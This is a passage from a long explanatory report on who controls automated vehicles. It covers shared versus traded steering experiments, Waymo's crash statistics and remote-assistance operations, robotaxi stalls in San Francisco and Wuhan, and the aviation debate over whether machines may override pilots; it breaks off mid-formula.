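The early simulator experiments mostly compared shared steering with ordinary driving. In a 2012 experiment by Mulder, Abbink and Boer, drivers with gentle guidance kept closer to the lane on mild curves than they did without it. They also did better than the guidance alone, tested with drivers' hands off the wheel, and Abbink describes the result as a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". But the guidance was weak by design, so its poor performance on its own doesn't show how shared steering compares with automation built to steer unaided.

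De Winter thinks haptic guidance improves lane-keeping too little to justify the trouble. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 simulator study by Melman and others, in which drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 centimetres from the middle of the lane with haptic guidance and 8.7 centimetres without it. On a wider road in another experiment, two kinds of guidance reduced the average from 23 centimetres to 14 and 16, a larger improvement that still may not matter much for safety. Abbink replies that the main purpose was always to have a driver who can cope when the automation fails, not to improve lane-keeping.

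In the Melman study, drivers with guidance also went faster, averaging 113.3 kilometres per hour against 105.7 without it. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the faster cars would have needed about 15 per cent more road to stop. That could easily cancel the benefit of being a centimetre closer to the middle. Drivers did not speed up when the guidance faded gradually above a certain speed. De Winter would prefer a speed limiter, which makes speeding impossible and doesn't need shared steering.

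De Winter also doubts that guidance preserves skill. Research on how people learn movements suggests that physically guiding someone's hand does not help them learn and may hold them back. A driver who has practised for years with a wheel that guides them might therefore steer worse without it. He suggests that moving between guided and unguided cars could even cause more deskilling than traded control, but both this and the claim that shared control causes less are speculation.

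### When the automation fails without warning

Abbink's best evidence is a 2008 experiment by Flemisch and colleagues. Just before a curve, a simulated sensor failed and the automation stopped steering without any signal. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while every driver who had left the steering to the automation went off the road.

De Winter replies that this requires a complete failure at the worst possible moment and a driver who has misunderstood the job, a combination he expects to be rare. The experiment did not measure how often automation fails, but it suggests that sharing control makes a failure much less dangerous, as Abbink's case requires.

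In *Who's the Boss?*, drivers knew that failures were coming and had more time. Eleven people steered a simulated vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour along a road with ten obstacles per run. They could see most obstacles about 4 seconds ahead. Two obstacles in each run were invisible to the driver, and the automation failed to detect another two, so driver and automation each had to cover for the other. The drivers tried three arrangements:

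| Arrangement | All obstacles hit | Hit when the driver couldn't see the obstacle | Hit when the automation missed the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haptic shared control | 6 of 330 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |
| Autopilot that the driver switched off with a button | 10 of 330 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Automation that took over when it predicted a collision | 22 of 330 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |

The driver or the automation alone would have hit 20 per cent of the obstacles, so all three arrangements helped a great deal. Shared control had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers using the autopilot did as well as drivers sharing control. Drivers may not need to be steering already if they are watching for a failure and have 4 seconds to press a button.

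The third arrangement did badly for another reason. The motor tried to steer around obstacles that drivers couldn't see, so they couldn't tell a correct swerve from a fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that drivers were often unwilling to let the automation steer.

In 2022 Petermeijer and others compared traded and shared control on a test track, using a real car and the same steering software for both. The software guided the car too close to a parked car. Drivers using traded control took over all the steering, which switched the automation off. Drivers using shared control could move the car over and keep the automation on, but they had to push against it. Drivers still preferred shared control. Petermeijer, reporting the study in the debate, adds that both experiences could be annoying enough to make people stop using the system.

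George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared both modes in a harder situation. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road at 50 kilometres per hour. In each of eight automated trials, the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect, and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. Half of each driver's trials used haptic shared control. In the other half, the automation gave up the steering as soon as the driver pushed on the wheel, and began to take it back after the driver had applied almost no force for a second.

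Drivers responded sooner when they shared control with the automation than when they traded it, and their peak force was lower and their minimum time to collision longer. The difference in response time was large, at 1.3 standard deviations, but the researchers detected the response differently in the two modes. They looked for the moment when driver and motor began to push against each other in sharing, and the moment when the automation gave way in trading. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because they measured it the same way in both modes, and it differed by only about a third of a standard deviation.

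The traded mode was also basic, with no warnings or takeover requests, and George and colleagues say that neither design represents the state of the art. A warning wouldn't have helped here, though, because a car can't warn of a motorcyclist it hasn't detected. The bigger limitation is that drivers met a failure in every trial and the experimenters had told them to expect some. The study can't show whether someone who has shared control with a reliable car for a year would still be ready for a failure.

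Drivers rated shared steering higher for control, understanding, safety and trust. They were more likely to feel that the car understood them when it pushed against them less, even though the software followed a fixed path and had no means of understanding anyone. Drivers who responded later to the failure tended to feel more in control. A driver's sense of control is therefore weak evidence of whether they could prevent a crash.

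### One second to steer

De Winter's strongest evidence comes from emergencies, where the driver may be the one who makes the mistake. For *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) had 48 people drive a simulator at a constant 60 kilometres per hour. The drivers steered by hand until a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead. The automation then swerved left around it.

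For 16 drivers, the automation disconnected the steering wheel when it swerved, so turning the wheel had no effect. The other 32 could still steer, half of them against a strong motor and half against a motor about a third as stiff. Each driver first met eight obstacles while the automation worked. In a final trial, the automation failed. For half of the drivers it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

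| Collisions | Driver disconnected | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation works | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Automation does nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation swerves into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The two-spring model explains most of this. Suppose a startled driver holds the wheel straight with about the same stiffness as the weak motor. Ignoring the wheel's tendency to centre itself, the weak motor turns the wheel half as far as intended, and the strong one three quarters as far. The strong motor's extra turn is useful in a correct swerve but harmful in a false one. Drivers with the strong motor said they had recognised the false swerve but could not overpower it in time.

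De Winter used these rates to estimate what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation worked in 99 per cent of them and steered into traffic in the other 1 per cent. For strong guidance the sum is

1,000 × (0.99 × 6/128 + 0.01 × 7/8) ≈ 55

The same calculation gives 10 collisions with the driver disconnected and 228 with weak guidance. If the automation is that reliable, keeping the driver involved causes many more crashes than it prevents.

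The point at which sharing becomes the better choice follows from the same rates. If r is the proportion of emergencies in which the automation works, disconnecting the driver and strong guidance cause equally many collisions when

1 − r = r × 6/128 + (1 − r) × 7/8

which gives r ≈ 0.73. The answer for weak guidance is also about 73 per cent. De Winter says that disconnecting the driver would still be better at 75 per cent, and he is right, but only just: the three figures are then 250, 254 and 264 collisions.

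That threshold is very uncertain because each failure rate comes from only eight drivers. If one more driver with the strong motor had escaped the false swerve, the break-even point against strong guidance would have risen from 73 to 84 per cent. The threshold also depends on how the automation fails. If it does nothing instead of swerving into traffic, the break-even points are 84 per cent against strong guidance and 69 per cent against weak. But with the automation inactive, all the drivers had ordinary steering, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

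A more serious problem is that the estimate treats false swerves as a proportion of emergencies. In the experiment, false swerves happened when the road was clear, and a real car spends nearly all its time on clear roads. Software could handle 99 per cent of emergencies correctly and still make far more false swerves than it meets emergencies. Disconnecting the driver is better than either kind of guidance if there are fewer than about 36 false swerves for every 100 real emergencies. If a driver needs emergency steering once in 200,000 kilometres, disconnection is better only if the car makes a false swerve into traffic less than once in about 550,000 kilometres. Good software may well achieve this, but the 99 per cent figure doesn't show that it does.

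The experimenters programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle, which favours it, so the zero in the first row of the table reflects an ideal machine. But every false swerve came with traffic in the opposite lane, which counts against the automation because that lane may be empty on a real road.

Abbink would leave emergency steering out of the debate. He accepts automatic braking and swerving at the last moment because they deal with situations beyond human ability, and his definition of shared control covers only tasks that either party could do alone. De Winter accuses him of protecting his argument by excluding the counterexamples. The experiment gives De Winter some support, since 12 of the 24 drivers whose automation did nothing still avoided the obstacle, which shows that the task was hard but not beyond human ability.

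Still, the guidance in this experiment came on only when an obstacle appeared, whereas Abbink proposes guidance that drivers feel all the time and learn to read. It is an open question whether that experience would stop them from fighting a sudden swerve. A car could also use both methods, with gentle guidance in normal driving and an automatic swerve as a last resort. The debate ends with a suggestion for research on such combinations.

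Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the motor's strength instead, so that the motor is strong when the automation's confidence is high and weak when confidence is low. This works as long as the confidence is justified, but if the software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian with high confidence, the motor would swerve the car at full strength.

### Does complexity decide it?

Petermeijer proposes to settle the debate between trading and sharing control by matching each to different roads. Trading control is better on a quiet motorway, where automation can steer accurately and issue takeover requests early. Sharing control is better on busier and less predictable roads, where the automation makes mistakes it doesn't detect and the driver can correct them as they happen. He expects that even shared control will need to be switched off in a crowded city centre. He presents this as a hypothesis,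 and bases his curves on reasoning rather than measurements.

The calculation for emergency steering has the same logic. The automation works less often in more difficult surroundings, and below some threshold of reliability it is better to keep the driver involved. That threshold depends on how much harm the driver does when the automation is right. It was low in the emergency experiment because drivers did a lot of harm, but it is higher in ordinary lane-keeping, where they do very little.

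Suppose shared steering leads to a crash on one bend in 10,000 that the automation would have taken safely, but saves four cars out of ten when the automation fails. Shared steering is then safer if the automation fails on more than about one bend in 4,000. Automation that works on 99.9 per cent of bends fails on one in 1,000, which is four times that rate. This supports Abbink on routine steering without contradicting de Winter on emergencies.

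Complexity is therefore only part of the answer. A city street is much more complicated for a car that confuses cyclists with road signs than for one that doesn't, and Waymo's driverless taxis already handle streets that Petermeijer's scheme would have left to a human driver. Time also matters, because a driver may have only a second to react to an obstacle hidden round the bend on a simple road, but plenty of time at a complicated junction at walking pace. It would be more accurate to say that sharing is worth its drawbacks where the automation may fail without detecting the failure and the driver can still intervene.

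The experiments fit this but don't test it. In the motorcyclist study, sharing worked better in traffic where the automation always failed, and in the emergency study, trading worked better where the automation nearly always worked. A proper test would use the same software in both modes, vary the traffic and the failure rate separately, and run long enough for drivers to become bored. It would also have to include switches between modes, because a car that shared control in towns and traded it on motorways would add the kind of transitions that cause mode errors.

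### What drivers can buy

George and colleagues report that most driving automation on sale is Level 2. Level 2 systems differ in whether the driver and car share the steering. Some switch off after a small steering input from the driver, which is traded control. Others keep guiding the wheel while the driver steers. This is a basic form of haptic shared control, and it has been sold for years as lane-keeping assistance.

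Drivers have not been especially fond of shared steering. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2017 study by David Kidd and others at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, in which drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable. Those cars are now old, and the drivers on the test track who preferred sharing suggest that better-tuned guidance might be more welcome. Comfort also affects safety, because a system can't help drivers who switch it off.

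Hands-free driving moves away from shared steering. A driver who isn't holding the wheel can't feel it push, so the motorway system that Mercedes is planning has to rely on displays, sounds and cameras while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Its designers can still choose whether the system switches off when the driver takes hold of the wheel or keeps helping to steer, as the horse does when the rider picks up the reins.

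## Cars without a driver and the staff who help them from afar

Trading control and sharing it both require somebody in the car who can drive, but nobody in a Level 4 car such as a Waymo taxi needs to be able to. No passenger has to put down a tablet and take the wheel at seven seconds' notice, and nobody has to watch the road for hours with nothing else to do, as the safety driver in Tempe was supposed to. One company chooses the software, runs the cars and decides where they go. It has the authority, most of the ability and clear responsibility, so this arrangement fits the HAVEit engineers' consistency rule better than a supervised car does. This is the delegated driving that Seppelt and Victor recommended.

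### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
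|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals include the uncertainty in Waymo's crash counts but not in the human rate. The first is the widest because Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had.

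Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, published the data and described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The human figures come from police records, which miss many crashes. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rate for serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

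The human rate includes drunk drivers and old cars. That is the right comparison for judging what happens when taxis like these replace ordinary driving, but an alert driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly addressed this by studying insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

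The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent and make up almost half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo does not assign fault, so the figures don't show how often another driver hit a taxi that had stopped unexpectedly. The comparison leaves out freeways. It is also too early to say much about deaths alone, because at the US average only three or four people would have died over this distance with human drivers.

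These results are very good, but they measure the cars and their remote staff together. They don't show how well the cars would do without help.

### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, a person outside the car gives it information or advice while the car drives itself. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link, so delay matters much more. If the picture takes 250 milliseconds to reach a remote driver and the command takes as long to return, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres in that time, even if the driver reacts instantly. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which reports on a 2026 investigation by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The investigation found no research that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

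Terken and Pfleging (2020), in *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users*, discuss a car that meets a rock in its lane. The only way past crosses a solid centre line, which the rules forbid, so the car may need a person to tell it that crossing is acceptable. With the tools in Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a request like this could go as follows:

1. The car stops and sends a request, which software assigns to a free agent with the right training.
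2. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the pictures to see how the scene developed.
3. The agent answers the car's question, tells it to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path across the line.
4. The car compares the path with what its sensors detect now. If a cyclist is coming the other way, it waits.
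5. When the road is clear, the car crosses the line and steers itself back, and the agent moves on to another request. If the car finds no safe way through, it stays where it is, and Waymo may have to send someone to fetch it.

The whole exchange usually takes seconds. Most of the time, according to Waymo, the car resolves the question before the agent has answered.

Companies differ in how much they let their remote staff do. Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, can give only information or advice. Tesla's reply describes a remote driving mode for use as a last resort. At Waymo, a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training.

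| Action | Who can start it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a path round an obstacle (Waymo) | The car or a remote agent | The car, and also the agent if the car is waiting for confirmation |
| Leaving the car's pre-approved driving behaviour (May Mobility) | The car or a remote agent | Either |
| Remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour (Tesla) | A remote agent, after other options have failed | The car, which has to grant access |
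| Braking or swerving to avoid a collision (Waymo) | The car | Nobody outside it |
| Getting out of a stopped car (Waymo) | The passenger | Nobody, although Waymo advises passengers to stay seated |

### What remote staff can see and change

Remote staff get much better information about the automation than the pilots Woods and Sarter studied. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, they can see what the car has detected and its planned next move. Like Bainbridge's operators, they join each scene without having followed it, but the rewind function helps them catch up. They also have more time than a driver facing a takeover request, because the car has usually stopped or can wait safely.

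Network delay is a fairly small part of the problem. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. A cyclist riding at 6 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 60 metres in the 10 seconds an agent might need to look and answer. It matters more that the car checks the scene again before it acts than that the network is fast.

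Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This gives both the agent and the car a chance to catch a mistake. If agents wrongly approve one path in 100 and the car catches nine in ten of those errors, one request in 1,000 ends in a bad move. But the car asks for help when its software is unsure, so it may catch far fewer than nine in ten.

A remote agent's mistake can lead a driverless car to break the law after it has correctly stopped. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five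 other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether delay had left the agent with an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and the bus was standing still. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Whatever the cause, the car could reject the agent's answer only if it had detected something that contradicted that answer, and it had requested help because it could not reliably identify what it was detecting.

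Remote staff can also help only when a car requests it. Waymo's agents do not watch the cars for trouble, and a car that makes a mistake without detecting it sends no request. This may matter at freeway roadworks. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101 on 5 November 2026. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. If the cars did not recognise that the road was closed, they would not have requested help.

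California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had already paused them once, in May, after similar incidents, and had recalled 3,871 vehicles to change their software. The US 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it would not have counted any that had occurred.

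### When many cars need help at once

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*.

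Waymo's ratio is good evidence that people are not secretly driving the cars. The fleet covered over 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an agent was on duty. A person driving at 20 miles per hour would need 17 hours to cover that distance.

Seventy agents are enough only if the cars need help at different times. If each answer takes 20 seconds, they can handle 210 requests a minute, enough for every car in the fleet to ask about four times an hour. But if 829 cars asked at the same moment, the last would wait about four minutes, even if the agents had nothing else to do.

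Waymo cars were driving in the affected part of San Francisco during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes wait for a remote agent to confirm that they may proceed. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

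Between noon and 11 pm, the fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the area. Over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an agent. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, had speculated that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the agents' recommendations. Waymo instead describes a queue in which many cars were waiting for a person to approve something they could already do.

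Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to staff. It can now mark an area as blacked out, so the cars have that information when they reach dark traffic lights, and an alert warns staff when requests start to surge. Adding agents would also have helped, but most of them would have had little to do on other days.

A larger stoppage followed in China on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads (Gioino, 2026, in Fortune). Police began receiving calls at 8:57 pm and went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). China then stopped issuing new licences for driverless cars (S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). These cars make fewer mistakes than human drivers in ordinary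 traffic, but unlike human drivers, a hundred of them can stop in the road at the same moment.

### What passengers can do

Lu, one of the passengers stranded in Wuhan, was stuck for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. According to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, his calls to the number on the car's screen kept getting cut off, and he finally reached customer service by another line. He could see that the car had stopped, but he couldn't find out what it would do next or get it to move, so it failed both team-player tests.

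Waymo contacts passengers when its software detects that a trip has been interrupted, and passengers can reach its support staff through the car's screen or the app. If the car can't go on, Waymo advises them to stay inside with their seat belts on, but lets them decide. The advice is sensible on a fast road, but the decision depends on traffic that passengers may not be able to see well. Tesla's remote staff can talk to passengers, unlock the doors and change the destination.

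Terken and Pfleging want passengers to have more say while the car is moving. They distinguish between strategic decisions (such as the destination and route), tactical ones (such as whether to overtake) and operational ones (steering and pedals). They would leave steering to the car but let passengers suggest manoeuvres. A passenger might ask the car to pass two slow lorries before an exit, or to edge forward when it has been waiting for minutes at a busy pedestrian crossing.

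Some of these requests are reasonable, such as taking a shortcut the passenger knows, but several involve breaking the speed limit or pushing into a stream of people who have right of way, which would put others at risk. Terken and Pfleging also cite a study in which even assertive drivers preferred a more defensive automated car. One participant did not want to be driven "by someone who drives the way I drive". A car could give passengers considerable authority over where it goes and when it stops without letting them decide how close it passes to a pedestrian.

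### What police and firefighters can do

Emergency workers are often the people who most urgently need to move a driverless car and are least prepared to do so. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin around the start of March 2026, a police officer, not Waymo's remote staff, got in and drove the car out of the way, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported. During the San Francisco power cut, emergency workers had moved at least two of the company's cars by hand.

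The officer in Austin could do this because the car had a steering wheel. Federal regulators are now moving to allow robotaxis without one, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). An officer who finds such a car in the way will have to move it by some other means or contact someone who can.

That makes it less clear that limiting remote driving improves safety. If staff can only advise and the car rejects their advice, the car stays put. Tesla's staff can drive a stopped car out of the way at up to 10 miles per hour, fast enough to move it 20 metres in under 5 seconds. But Tesla then has to secure the remote link, because an outsider might try to use it to steer the cars. Aurora has chosen not to let anyone steer its vehicles remotely.

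California's rules of April 2026 address several of these problems. Companies must support emergency workers' training and tell them how to remove a car from the road (Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026)). They must also answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds and provide access to a manual override (Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). Officials can send an electronic message that requires cars to leave an area, so they can redirect a whole fleet at once. Texas is introducing licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked emergency workers there, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

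These rules should make the cars easier to direct, but answering a phone call does not by itself move a car. An officer on the road also needs to know whether the car has recognised a hand signal or is about to drive off, which a human driver would show with a nod.

### Rules on remote staff

California's new rules require remote drivers to have a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driving licence (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The state had originally proposed a permit for both. The rules also set training standards for both groups.

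There are no federal standards for remote staff. Senator Markey plans a bill that would regulate where they work, how much delay is acceptable, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey). About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and keeps the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that the staff were assisting the cars, not driving them.

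All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests reveals little because its cars settle most questions on their own. That is a fair point about requests, but it doesn't justify withholding how often a car could not continue until someone answered. This figure would show how much the cars depend on people and how badly a fleet might stall if the staff were busy.

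### Whether the problem disappears or moves

The problem disappears for the person who would otherwise be driving, because a passenger can't lose track of which mode the car is in, forget how to steer or respond too late. The crash figures suggest that this prevents serious injuries. Remote staff also avoid some of the difficulties that make a supervising driver unreliable. An agent who serves a whole fleet handles unusual scenes all the time and so stays in practice, unlike the owner of a Level 3 car.

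The car still poses a problem for people who depend on it without driving it. The agent in Michigan had to understand the car's request, Lu had to find out why his taxi had stopped, and the officer in Austin had to get a car out of an ambulance's way. Klein and his co-authors would say that the officer had no Basic Compact with the car, since nobody had asked the officer to work with it. A company can't train every passer-by the way it can train its own agents, and a service that is convenient for its customers may cause problems for people who never chose to use it.

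Stalled cars are a much smaller problem than the crashes that driverless cars avoid, at least on city streets. Waymo's cars avoided about 55 serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every 5 million miles. In February 2026, the fleet drove that far in little more than a week. Stalled cars would therefore have to seriously injure or kill somebody nearly every week to cancel the benefit. None of the reported stalls suggests harm on that scale, though crash databases don't record harm caused by delayed ambulances.

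The same calculation isn't yet possible for other companies. Nuro, for example, told Markey that it had driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have had about 0.4 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so an average driver would be expected to have a clean record too.

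## Who decides when the person and the machine disagree

A Waymo taxi can reject a path that a remote agent proposes, and the agent cannot overrule it. Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, thought that no aircraft should have that power over its pilots. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), he argued that pilots must be in command because they are ultimately responsible for safety. American regulations give the captain almost unlimited authority to ensure it. Sidney Dekker sets out the same principle for controllers in *HindSight* (2014), a magazine about air traffic safety. He recalls that Billings had already come across automated systems that limited controllers' authority in ways that were not obvious to them.

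Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, reply that the principle is correct in some situations but not in others. They argue that a machine must be able to take authority without asking when a person has not noticed a danger or has noticed it too late to act.

### The case for human command

Responsibility alone doesn't justify human command, since a legislature could shift it to the manufacturer. Billings also wanted people in command because he expected digital equipment to fail in ways nobody could predict, and someone then has to notice the failure, correct its effects and keep flying. Aircraft also break in ways their designers did not foresee, as when an engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in 1989. People can pick out a signal from noise, reason under uncertainty and use analogies to solve new problems. Billings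 thought computers might never match that flexibility. Computers have come much closer since 1991, but a cockpit system still has only the data its sensors provide.

Billings was also wary of limits that a pilot cannot override, because they put the designer in command. The computers of the Airbus A320 keep its bank angle and pitch within fixed limits, which the pilot can exceed only by switching off part of the system or flying too slowly for it to operate. Billings preferred the approach of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, whose pilots could override similar protection by pushing harder on the controls. He cited a crew who had to bank a wide-body airliner by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several pilots who exceeded the legal limits on g-force and in nearly every case recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Such cases show that pilots sometimes need to exceed the normal limits, but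 they don't include crashes that a hard limit prevented, because uneventful flights produce no reports. Billings admitted that these emergencies were too rare to be much evidence for either design.

He called automation "insubordinate" if it could make a bad situation worse against the pilot's wishes. His example was an engine controller that cut an engine to idle when it detected the engine turning too fast, even if the other engines weren't running.

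The principle still gives machines plenty to do. Billings wanted them to monitor pilots, warn them, and ask for confirmation before an irreversible action. At least twice, pilots had shut off the fuel to both engines of an airliner in flight. He also pointed to ground proximity warnings, which airlines introduced in the 1970s. Crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground then declined sharply, although the warning system did not control the aircraft. This is good evidence that warnings work when the crew has time to respond. Billings accepted that automation has to do tasks that people can't do quickly enough, and the disagreement is mostly about who may start the automation.

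### A driver who fails to brake

In Inagaki and Sheridan's first case, the car ahead slows sharply and a distracted driver does not brake. The computer in the driver's car can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. It first assesses whether the situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is already braking, but it may be wrong about either.

In their notation, U means that the situation really is unsafe and S that it is safe. NA means that the driver is taking no action. Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement, and the vertical bar means "given that". P("U"|U) is therefore the probability that the computer judges a situation unsafe when it is unsafe, and P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it correctly detects that the driver is not braking. IA means that the driver initiates the necessary action, so P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver brakes on hearing the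 warning. The probability of preventing the crash with a warning is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

and with automatic braking it is

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer recognises 98 per cent of dangerous situations and 99 per cent of drivers who are not braking, and 80 per cent of drivers respond to the warning in time. A warning then prevents the crash with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.776, and automatic braking with probability 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.970.

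Braking can never do worse than a warning on this measure, because it removes a factor that cannot be greater than 1. This follows from Inagaki and Sheridan's assumptions that the computer's two judgements fail independently and that braking always prevents the crash. Real emergency braking sometimes only reduces the speed of impact.

What counts against automatic braking is the harm it does when the computer is wrong. If the road is safe and the driver has no reason to brake, the probability of a false intervention is

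P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

where P("U"|S) is the probability that the computer judges a safe situation to be unsafe. The formula is the same for a false warning and for false braking, but false braking is worse, because the car behind may run into the driver's car.

The computer may also fail to detect that the driver is already braking. Inagaki and Sheridan consider this a small problem because a car can easily detect a pressed brake pedal, and if the computer did fail, the driver would only feel the car brake slightly harder than expected.

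### Ten dangers in a million situations

These formulas give the chance of success in a dangerous situation and the chance of a mistake in a safe one. They leave out how common each kind of situation is, and drivers meet far more safe situations than dangerous ones.

Suppose that in a million situations where the driver is not braking, 10 are dangerous and 999,990 are safe, and that the computer mistakes one safe situation in 1,000 for a dangerous one. Automatic braking prevents 9.7 crashes, about two more than the 7.8 prevented by a warning. But the car also brakes unnecessarily about 990 times (999,990 × 0.001 × 0.99), or roughly 500 times for each extra crash prevented. Fewer than one in 100 automatic brakings are justified. If one false braking in 500 led to an equally serious crash, automatic braking would lose its advantage over a warning.

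A computer that is right about 99.9 per cent of safe situations is therefore not nearly accurate enough to control the brakes. As a remedy, Inagaki and Sheridan discuss letting the computer collect more information and decide as late as possible. This suits automatic braking, because brakes respond quickly, but late warnings are of little use.

Suppose waiting reduces false alarms to one in a million safe situations, but the computer now recognises only 90 per cent of dangerous situations in time.

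| Design | Crashes prevented | False interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 7.8 | 990 warnings |
| Early braking | 9.7 | 990 brakings |
| Late braking | 8.9 | 1 braking |

In this example, late braking prevents more crashes than an early warning and hardly ever brakes unnecessarily. A car can also do both, warning early while the driver can still respond and braking automatically if the driver doesn't. The warning still has to be reasonably accurate. If drivers began to ignore it after 990 false alarms, and only half responded to a real warning, it would prevent 4.9 crashes instead of 7.8.

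### A driver who changes lanes into danger

In the second case, a driver starts to move into the next lane without noticing a faster car coming up from behind in that lane. The computer reverses the order of its checks. It first checks whether the driver intends to change lanes, for example by detecting more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then whether the lane is clear.

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish soft protection from hard protection. With soft protection, the steering wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it and change lanes. With hard protection, the car temporarily ignores the driver's steering. The A320's limits are hard, and the MD-11's were soft.

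If A means that the driver is about to act, hard protection prevents the crash with probability

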